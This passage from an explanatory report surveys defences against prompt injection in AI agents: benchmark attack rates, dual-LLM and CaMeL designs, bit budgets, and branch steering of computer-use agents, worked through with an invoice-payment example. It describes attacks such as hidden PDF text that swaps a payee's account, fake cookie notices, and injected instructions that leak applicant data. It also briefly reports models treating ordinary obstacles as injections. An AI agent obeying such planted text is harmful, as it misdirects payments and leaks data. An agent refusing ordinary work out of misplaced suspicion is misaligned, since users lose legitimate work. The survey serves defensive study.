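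Anthropic also reports tests with stronger attackers. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. For browsing, the attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without and with Anthropic's extra safeguards. These were the probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browsing.

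| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.3% → 0.09% | 9.70% → 2.42% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% | 86.87% → 34.09% |
| Computer use | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 2.50% → 1.93% |
| Browsing | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% | 6.04% → 0.09% |

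In all of these tests, the models reasoned in writing before acting. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had also used written reasoning, so those cards' comparisons of runs with and without thinking are unreliable.

In the two coding rows, the success rate depends heavily on the attacker. Against Opus 5, the earlier attacker succeeded in under 3% of attempts, while the stronger one, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 91%. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker found at least one successful attack in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and risk detection if they keep trying, which is a reasonable objection to the absolute numbers. But an attacker can send any number of emails to the invoice mailbox, and can practise on a copy of a popular agent product.

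Fable 5.1's own results are hard to interpret because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when a classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk. In coding, the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 all came on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, not on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 2,826 requests may have contained milder attacks, since the classifier had let them through. An agent's resistance is still limited by the weakest model that may answer.

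Agents that work through a screen have improved the most at resisting prompt injection. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded in 17.8% to 20.0% of computer-use tests, depending on how the model reasoned. In browser tests, safeguards lowered the rate from 80% to 7%. On the same tests, the rates for the later Claude Mythos Preview were about 0.4% for computer use and 0.7% for browsing without safeguards. Anthropic then reported further gains in coding, computer use and browsing when it released Opus 5. The screen is still the weakest surface for Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

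OpenAI's figures come from different tests. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍, 2026) reports from OpenAI's October card that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and the smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. Both exceeded 99.7% on tests of whether a model ranks conflicting instructions correctly. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test the models, so the scores may be less informative about other kinds of attacker. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, which suggests that suspicion has drawbacks too.

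The German consultancy ctsd reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the more capable GPT-6 Astra has a failure rate of 8.5% on indirect injections, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. The 4.8% figure matches Opus 5's Gray Swan score with 15 attempts, so the test was probably the same.

These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. A company should use the results for the exact version it runs.

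### A zero and its sequel

In August 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic posted an outside testing company's results for Opus 5 in auto mode. The company had run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Later that month, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi tested whether that result would hold against a purpose-built attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that the agent, when asked to summarise a website, ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts.

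The sample was small and the attack targeted one product, so the result isn't a general failure rate. But it repeats the pattern of 2025, when the measured attack success rate against a defence was close to zero until someone studied it. wunderwuzzi advises running such an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, whether or not auto mode is on.

Newer models are clearly harder to hijack, and the company should prefer one with good results. But even a low hijack rate can matter because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If one attempt in a thousand worked, as in Fable 5.1's Gray Swan result, the attacker could expect about one success.

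The computer-use and browser results cover screenshots, but Anthropic's card has no separate results for PDFs and none for audio, so any claim that the model would resist instructions in a voicemail is an extrapolation. The tests also measure only whether a model follows a planted instruction, so they don't show whether it would treat a false account number as correct.

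## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

The company can keep the PDF, the voicemail and the screenshot out of the privileged model's context and have a second model read them. The privileged model can't follow an instruction it never receives, so the company doesn't have to rely on it to ignore a stranger's words. The second model has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.

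The agent still has to use what the files contain, since an invoice agent that gets no information from invoices is secure but useless. The protection therefore depends on what the model that reads the files may pass back, and on where those answers go.

### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes an assistant with three parts. The planner receives the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content, and Willison assumes this model may go rogue at any moment. The controller is ordinary software that carries out the planner's requests and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`.

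In his example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email but doesn't show it to the planner.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
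6. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The planner receives only the request and two variable names. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but this can only affect the summary it writes.

A quarantined model can also look at a screenshot or listen to a voicemail directly, so hidden lettering or altered sound would mislead only a model without tools. Researchers have tested this kind of separation on text and screenshots. None of the tests described here used recordings, so the protection against a hostile voicemail is inferred from the design.

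Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much harder to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets the quarantined model's text reach the planner. The proposal also does little to protect the person who reads the summary, who may believe a false statement or follow a link in it.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists Willison's idea among six ways to build an agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects outside the agent.

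- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** a planner directs a quarantined model and handles its output only by name.
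- **Code-then-execute:** the planner writes a whole program that calls tools and quarantined models.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes material, such as the user's own prompt, from the context once the agent no longer needs it.

Their map-reduce example is an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only yes or no for whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes", but an attacker could get the same result by sending an ordinary invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats any other file, because each model reads only one.

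The patterns can be combined, and each gives up some flexibility for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models could offer reliable guarantees.

### How much an answer can carry

Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. Later designs extend this by having software check each answer against an output schema, which declares the form the answer must take.

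Information theory provides a way to measure how far a schema narrows the channel. If it permits *n* different answers, one answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

| Question to the quarantined model | Permitted answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an invoice? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of 16 suppliers sent it? | 16 | 4 |
| How many items does it list, from 0 to 40? | 41 | 5.4 |
| What is the 18-digit account number? | 10¹⁸ | 60 |
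| What does it say, in 500 characters from a set of 64? | 64⁵⁰⁰ | 3,000 |

The bits add up over successive answers. The answers to twenty yes/no questions about one email can carry 20 bits, enough to select one of about a million possibilities. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which the planner writes a program. CaMeL retried a program after a security check had blocked it. Each retry could reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

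*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a running count of these bits. The agent deducts the full capacity of each restricted answer that reaches the planner from an influence budget, β. Each "OK" or "FAIL" that hidden data could have affected uses one bit of a feedback budget, σ. If everything except the attacker's content stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible behaviour. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change that behaviour. The software seals free text, so the planner can pass it to a tool by name but can't read it.

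The guarantee is sound but loose. In tests on tasks whose plans depended on a document, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. A total of 24 bits would allow about 17 million behaviours. Counting bits also limits only how many different things an attacker can make the agent do, not how bad the worst of them is. One bit is enough to do damage if the agent pays on "yes" and waits on "no".

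The type of answer the reading model returns matters as much as its size. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the planner see numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list, reasoning that none of these can express an instruction. A long enough series of numbers could still encode text, so the researchers also cap the length of lists.

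The safety of short text is harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely receive method names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation. Thirty characters from a set of 64 can carry 180 bits. Willison (2025) doubts that such names are safe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, his review of their paper, because a creative attacker might invent a name that itself suggests a destructive command.

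### What the narrow channel costs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without restricted answers. The table gives results before and after the restriction.

| Agent and model | What the planner receives | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | A list of proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
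| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug, and file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, because their planners need only a few numbers or dates. The bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer tasks because it had to work without the written explanation in the bug report.

Paying an invoice is closer to the calendar task, since it requires a supplier, an amount and perhaps a due date. Writing to a supplier about a disputed delivery is closer to the bug report. The three zeros don't cover false information. A dishonest review can still earn a high score, and Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent deception.

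### An invoice with hidden text

In a dual-LLM design, the planner might write the following steps for one of the clerk's invoices, where `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```
file    = attachment(message, "invoice")
amount  = ask_reader(file, "What is the total?", number)
account = ask_reader(file, "Which account should be paid?", text)
pay(account, amount)
```

Suppose the PDF contains hidden instructions to make a second payment. The quarantined model may follow them, but it has no payment tool, and the program calls `pay` only once, so the injection can't add a payment. Dongol builds this limit into a formal model of dual-LLM agents, in which an injection can only corrupt an answer.

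The quarantined model also supplies the account number, so the same hidden text can make it return the attacker's account, and the program will pay that account without departing from the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged this flaw in his pattern after CaMeL's developers pointed it out. In their example, an agent sends a document to an email address it finds in meeting notes, so an attacker who can write in the notes can have the document sent elsewhere.

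For invoices, the planner can avoid the question altogether by replacing the line that asks for the account:

```
supplier = ask_reader(file, "Which supplier sent this?", one of 16)
account  = register[supplier]
```

The attacker's influence over the destination falls from 60 bits to 4, and all 16 possible accounts belong to real suppliers. A false answer can still send the money to the wrong supplier. If the email's verified domain already identifies the supplier, the program doesn't need to call the quarantined model.

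*Trident* uses a similar arrangement for a caterer's invoice with an injected line about new bank details. The planner receives 1 bit indicating whether the email contains an invoice and 1.58 bits identifying which of three vendors on file sent it. The software takes the bank account from that vendor's record. The amount comes from the invoice, so the attacker can falsify it, but only up to a cap. Such limits depend on policies that check extracted values before a tool uses them, and the basic dual-LLM pattern has no such policies.

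A loop that pays every invoice the quarantined model reports is also vulnerable, because hidden text can make the model report an invoice that doesn't exist. The program then makes an extra payment even though its code hasn't changed. It is safer for ordinary software to count the attachments and allow at most one payment for each.

The quarantined model can also leak whatever it receives. If it drafts a reply to supplier A with supplier B's invoice in its prompt, text hidden in A's invoice could make it copy B's prices into the draft. The planner wouldn't detect this, since it never reads the draft. Each call should therefore start with an empty context and receive only the files it needs.

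### Tasks that depend on what a document says

The clerk's request specifies the actions, which are to pay for the goods that have arrived and write to suppliers whose invoices have problems. If the request were instead "sort out whatever this supplier needs", a planner that can't read the email would have little information about which actions to plan.

*Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark for this situation with 45 text tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on content that an attacker can alter. CaMeL, which writes its program before reading anything, let no attacks through but completed fewer than 10% of runs. With GPT-4.1 it completed 116 of 1,215. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. These two failures account for most of the incomplete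 runs, so the result doesn't show how much early planning by itself lowers the completion rate.

Trident's planner can revise its plan after each restricted answer. Across four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, compared with 20% to 68% for an undefended agent. When users approved every request from the software, attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of runs, compared with 13% to 68% for the undefended agent. No attack would have succeeded if users had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

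Sealed text, policies and approvals stopped the attacks. The bit budgets played no part, because the researchers had set them too high to matter. When the researchers replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, the attack success rate fell only from 4.1% to 3.1%, and completion fell from 54% to 49%. Trident requested about one approval per run. The researchers deliberately tested older models, since newer ones resist many of the benchmark's attacks on their own.

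### Planning before anyone has seen the screen

This design seems poorly suited to an agent that operates a computer, because the agent normally takes a new screenshot after every click to decide what to do next, so its planner constantly reads untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., January 2026) tests whether a planner can work without ever seeing the screen.

The planner writes a complete program in advance. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and sends the program's questions about the screen to a quarantined vision model. The answers determine which branch the interpreter takes and where it clicks, but they never go back to the planner.

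The program has to cope with whatever happens to be on the screen. Foerster and colleagues studied plans that had worked and found that they tended to follow the same routine, which they then wrote into the planner's instructions as observe-verify-act:

1. **Observe.** The vision model describes the screen, or software lists the elements of the page.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the description with a prediction in the program, such as "a cookie notice is visible". It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter chooses a branch accordingly.
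3. **Act.** The vision model finds the coordinates of a button or text box, and the interpreter clicks or types. It then checks whether the screen has changed.

For example, a user might ask for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The program has to check whether a browser is open, then whether it already shows a weather site, and it needs a branch for each possibility. The planner's instructions also include routines for common steps, such as closing cookie notices and recovering from failed clicks.

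The table breaks down the difference in size between these plans and those for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, basic instructions | Screen tasks, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

On any given attempt, roughly half of the steps in the longest plans are fallbacks that don't run. In AgentDojo plans, 79% of branches depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter, compared with 9% in the observe-verify-act plans, where the rest depend on what the screen shows or whether an action worked. An attacker who controls part of the screen can therefore try to influence far more branches in the observe-verify-act plans.

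### Five attempts against one

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld with GPT-5 as the planner and three vision models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small open models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA. They report pass@*k*, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in *k* attempts.

| Task set | Vision model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved undefended | UI-TARS | 41.7% | 65.0% |
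| Same 60 tasks | OpenCUA | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Same 60 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3% | 68.3% |
| 76 tasks that OpenCUA had solved undefended | OpenCUA | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| 109 tasks that Claude had solved undefended | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| All 339 tasks that a script can check | UI-TARS | 15.0% | Not measured (22.7% at pass@3) |

According to the paper's abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from Claude's result in the table, where the defended agent solved 62 of 109 tasks with five attempts at each. The 109 tasks are those that undefended Claude had solved in a single run of at most 15 steps, so its score on them is 100% by construction. With one attempt at each task, the defended agent solved 31, or 28%.

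The difference matters because an agent can achieve its pass@5 score in practice only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. Foerster and colleagues suggest generating several plans in parallel and selecting the best, but didn't build a selector. The invoice agent can't run all five plans, because a failed attempt may already have sent money.

The 28% figure probably makes the design look worse than it is. Undefended Claude may have solved some of the 109 tasks by luck and might fail them in a second run, and the defended agent might solve tasks outside the set. Only the UI-TARS test avoids this problem, because it used all 339 tasks. The defended agent solved 51 with one attempt and the undefended agent solved 60, so the design retained 85% of performance. But the defended agent had GPT-5 to do its planning, while the undefended agent used UI-TARS alone, so this comparison doesn't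 isolate how much separation reduces performance either.

The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. This compares the defended agent's success rate after three attempts (29.0%) with the undefended agent's after one (24.4%). Both rates include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default. With one attempt each, the defended agent did slightly worse.

The results show that the planner's instructions matter a great deal. On the 60-task set with UI-TARS, observe-verify-act raised pass@3 from 18.3% to 58.3%. The choice of planner seems to matter more than the choice of vision model. The three vision models scored within about three points of each other on the same 60 tasks, while nine planners solved between 4 and 12 tasks out of 17. Those planners all date from 2025, so current models would probably do better, but how much better is uncertain.

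### Token costs

On 17 tasks, the upfront design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also built a variant in which the planner writes one step at a time, without access to the contents of tool results. This variant used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent because it sends the planner the full history at every step. On the 60-task set, it solved 33.3% with one attempt and 66.7% with five, so the extra tokens brought little benefit.

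The model fees were $5.40 for the upfront design and $76.07 for the variant. The defended figures come from pass@5 runs, so neither ratio cleanly measures the cost of one attempt. The upfront design also shifted the token mix toward output, which usually costs more than input. It produced about 35 times as much output as the undefended agent, mostly as long plans.

Planning step by step also weakens the isolation. The planner has to see the yes/no answers to choose its next step, and it could learn a lot about the screen by asking repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues limited each run to 15 screen actions and 70 calls in total, and limited each stored answer to five uses.

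### Branch steering

An attacker who can't give the planner new instructions can still try branch steering, in which a false visual cue causes the vision model to return a wrong answer that sends the program down a harmful branch it already contains. The cue must be visible when the program checks the screen, and the attacker needs some idea of what the program will do next.

The advertisements disguised as cookie notices worked because closing such notices is a predictable early step in most browsing tasks. A program uses the same routine on every site and has no record of which notices are genuine. In a longer version of the attack, the false notice appeared on a page the agent reached later, which made the notice harder to connect with the result.

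Another attack altered the pixels of a banner on a page about medicines. The user had asked for a database of natural products, but UI-TARS chose the link to a particular drug and gave a plausible reason. The attack required access to the vision model's internals. It is a single demonstration without a success rate, but it shows that an attacker doesn't always need a fake button.

Blocking every such influence would make the agent useless, because it has to react to what is on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) sets a more practical goal, which it calls data-flow integrity. Observations may affect which branch the agent takes and which values it uses, as long as the outcome stays within what the user authorised. For example, the agent may close a genuine cookie notice but must not end up on an attacker's site.

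### Two redundancy checks

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false answers by checking them against a second source. DOM Consistency compares the vision model's answer with the DOM, the browser's structured description of the page. Multi-Modal Consensus uses another model, from a different developer, to check whether the answer fits the screenshot.

| | DOM Consistency | Multi-Modal Consensus |
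|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notices detected | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms on ordinary tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

The samples are small, and the two checks were tested on different kinds of advertisement, so the table doesn't show which is better. Both missed about half of the attacks and interrupted about a fifth of ordinary tasks within five attempts. Nearly all the false alarms were genuine cookie notices flagged as fake. The altered banner got past both checks, and Multi-Modal Consensus raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

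DOM Consistency depends on how the page labels its advertisements, and some formats let the advertiser change those labels. Multi-Modal Consensus has a more basic problem because it uses one model to judge another's reading of the same picture, and a convincing forgery can fool both. Stricter checks would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

One of the failed attacks suggests that narrower questions are a simpler precaution. Some plans specified a button instead of anything that resembled a cookie notice. Standard image advertisements can't contain real buttons, so the attack failed against those plans. Narrow questions make false answers less likely, although an advertiser who can supply code could still add a button.

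### What control-flow integrity still prevents

Foerster and colleagues argue that the guarantee is worth having even though branch steering gets around it. The more harm an attacker wants to do, the more the existing plan has to help:

| Attacker's goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Open the attacker's website | One false answer during a routine step |
| Make the task fail | One false answer |
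| Redirect a payment | A plan that already makes one, an agent that is logged in, and at least two false answers that fit together |
| Leak data | A plan that reads data and then sends something, with false answers at both steps |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible |

This argument is strong for an agent that mostly browses the web, but weaker for the invoice agent, whose plans nearly always include reading private documents, sending mail and making payments. An attacker who emails an invoice can expect the plan to include those steps.

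Software can also check a written plan against a policy before it runs, and a person can approve it, although few clerks would read 213 lines of code with 40 branches. The split also helps with confidentiality, because the company can run the vision model on its own computers and use an outside provider's planner without showing that provider any invoices.

The guarantee's value also depends on what the planned actions mean. A plan with one click guarantees that the agent won't click twice, but not what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues leave translating clicks into meaningful actions to future work. Until someone solves that problem, the invoice agent should call the payment service directly instead of operating the bank's website, so that software can check the recipient and the amount.

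## Attaching capabilities to extracted values

To check a payment properly, software needs a record of where the account number came from. A number from the supplier register looks just like one planted in a PDF as hidden text, and in the basic dual-LLM pattern the payment tool accepts either.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps the planner and the quarantined model but adds a capability, or tag, to every value.

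### How CaMeL handles a request

The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. Willison notes that CaMeL's developers chose Python because language models already write it well. An interpreter then runs the program and records which earlier values went into each new value.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a tag as having two parts, *Sources*, which record where the value came from, and *Readers*, which list who may see it. These correspond to the integrity and confidentiality labels described earlier, but belong to individual values. Parts of a tool's output can therefore have different tags. In a calendar event, for instance, the description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if another person did.

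Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments with their tags and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. In the banking part of AgentDojo, for example, a policy lets the agent change the user's password only if the new password came from a trusted source. When a policy denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

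### An invoice with the wrong account number

For one of the clerk's invoices, the planner might write this program, where `ask_reader` again calls the quarantined model:

```
supplier = register.find(verified_domain(message))
file     = attachment(message, "invoice")
account  = ask_reader(file, "Which account should be paid?", text)
amount   = ask_reader(file, "What is the total?", number)
pay(supplier, account, amount)
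```

By the last line, the interpreter has these tags:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier` | Mail server, register | Staff |
| `account` | Invoice PDF, quarantined model | Staff and the supplier |
| `amount` | Invoice PDF, quarantined model | Staff and the supplier |

The company's policy for payments could be:

```
policy for pay(supplier, account, amount):
    deny if supplier has any source except clerk, register or mail server
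    deny if account differs from register[supplier].account
    deny if amount is above register[supplier].limit
    otherwise allow
```

If hidden text in the PDF makes the quarantined model return an attacker's account number, the number doesn't match the register, so the interpreter blocks the payment and the clerk learns why. Without the rule about the supplier's sources, a program that let the quarantined model name the supplier could pay the wrong company, because that company's account would match its own register entry.

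The program could instead take the account only from the register. But if it also reads the account from the PDF, the clerk can spot a mismatch, which may mean that someone has altered the invoice.

The reader lists also keep supplier B's prices out of a message to supplier A. Only staff may read a draft based on both invoices, so an email policy that checks the recipient against the list blocks the message, whatever the draft contains.

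A false amount can still pass the policy check. Suppose the company owes £4,300, the limit is £5,000 and the invoice is for £4,800. The supplier is genuine, the account matches and the amount is under the limit, so the policy allows the payment. The tag shows that the amount came from the PDF, which is also true of accurate invoices, so it can't reveal the error. To catch it, the company needs to compare the amount with its own record, such as the purchase order.

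### Tagged and untagged agents

Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to study small model agents, including dual-LLM agents with and without CaMeL-style tags. An agent passes if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, they could also do so by sending other content to the same agent with a model that ignores injections.

In the untagged case, the plan reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, gives both to the quarantined model, and sends the model's draft reply to the attacker. The reply should depend only on the email, but an injection can make the model copy the notes into the reply. The leak needs no extra tool call because the plan already includes the call that sends the reply to the attacker.

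With tags, the reply counts as private because the notes were among its inputs, so the software refuses to send it. Dongol proved that this agent is secure no matter how the quarantined model behaves. But the software also refuses the legitimate reply, so the agent is secure because it never replies. A better plan would draft the reply from the email alone. Refusals can also leak the notes if the error message shows the attacker the contents of the refused request. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

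Tags can also miss information that a program reveals by which branch it takes. In Dongol's third case, the plan queries the quarantined model, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so either message passes the tag check. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns one bit about them.

This result applies to CaMeL's normal mode, in which tags follow data but not the conditions the program tested. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values with those conditions and is meant to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

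The proofs concern leaks, but payments have the same weakness. A doctored delivery screenshot can cause a payment whose arguments all have acceptable tags. In normal mode, the tags don't show that the payment depended on the screenshot. In strict mode, the policy could detect the dependence and refuse the payment.

### Where CaMeL loses track

Garby and colleagues found further gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. It updates a variable's tag only in the branch that the program takes. If a secret makes the program skip a branch, a variable the branch would have changed keeps its public tag, although its value now reveals something about the secret. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted. This bug is serious for an agent that writes emails, but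 a programmer can fix it without changing the design.

Tags can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three CaMeL agents: one that read a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained an injected instruction. The instruction did not reach the first two planners, but the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as the user's words and added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

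The mailbox agent and the payment agent described earlier could fail in the same way. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that the planner can use only by name. The interpreter blocks any request whose instruction depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags.

The test used a version of AgentDojo with several agents and no policies. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the two-part requests. Every successful attack on separate CaMeL agents used the route just described. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring how much the strongest models gain.

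### How many tasks CaMeL completes

CaMeL can lower the completion rate in two ways. The planner has to write its program without seeing any data, and the policies then block some of the calls. Three studies help to separate these effects:

| Comparison | Test | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence → CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 83.0% → 53.6% |
| No defence → CaMeL without policies | AssetOpsBench, five models | 21.6 points lower on average |
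| CaMeL without policies → with policies | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% → 37.5% |
| CaMeL without policies → with policies | AgentDojo banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% → 37.5% |

The first row comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which uses the score from CaMeL's developers because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce it. Under attack, CaMeL completed 54.5% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the undefended agent. The attack success rate fell from 57.7% to zero.

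The AssetOpsBench result is from Peters-Gill and colleagues. In this benchmark, a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less, at 13.4 points on average, so better planners seem to cope better with writing a program in advance.

Better planners won't remove the cost of the policies. The banking figures, from Garby and colleagues, are rough because they cover only 16 tasks with three runs each. But Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it also completed 6 of the 16, or 37.5%. Across AgentDojo, CaMeL blocked 26 of 97 plans although nobody was attacking:

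| Environment | Plans that CaMeL blocked |
|---|---|
| Banking | 8 of 16 |
| Slack | 10 of 21 |
| Office workspace | 7 of 40 |
| Travel | 1 of 20 |

The policies interfered most with agents that send money or messages, and the invoice agent does both.

Garby and colleagues' reruns also raise the question of whether the policies are worth halving the completion rate on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attack runs without the policies, or fewer than 1%, and in none of 588 with them. But in about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never call, so separating the models was usually enough. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who targets the account number, which is the obvious way to attack an invoice agent.

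CaMeL also uses more tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues state that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, but the medians in their table give lower ratios, about 1.8 and 2.2. Average use is about 3.6 and 6.1 times as high with CaMeL as without a defence, so a minority of tasks must use far more tokens than the rest. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

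A simpler filter that rewrites tool results also stopped every fixed attack in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' main test, and the agent using it completed 74% of tasks. However, some attacks tailored to the filter got past it.

### Writing and maintaining the policies

Someone has to write the policies and decide how to tag tool outputs. CaMeL's AgentDojo setup required 28 policies for tools with side effects and tagging decisions for 46 other tools. It covered only four simulated workplaces, with no staff turnover, new suppliers or exceptions.

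The tools also need better documentation. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for that output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the return format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a fixed set of tools.

Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any design that asks users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's system for access rules.

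This concern is strongest for a general assistant, whose user may ask for almost anything. An accounts department already has approved suppliers, spending limits and purchase orders, so much of the work is putting existing rules into code. But someone needs to be responsible for keeping the rules current, because if a supplier really changes banks and nobody updates the register, the agent will block every payment to it.

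### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call. By then the agent may have read 40 invoices and sent several emails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs.

CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite-state machine, which represents every state the program can reach and every step it can take from there. A model checker then searches the machine for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner and requests a corrected program. No tool has run at this stage and no model has processed a file, so this feedback can't carry anything from the files to the planner.

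The rules can cover the order of steps and steps that must eventually happen, which a check on a single call can't easily express. Two rules for the invoice agent might be:

```
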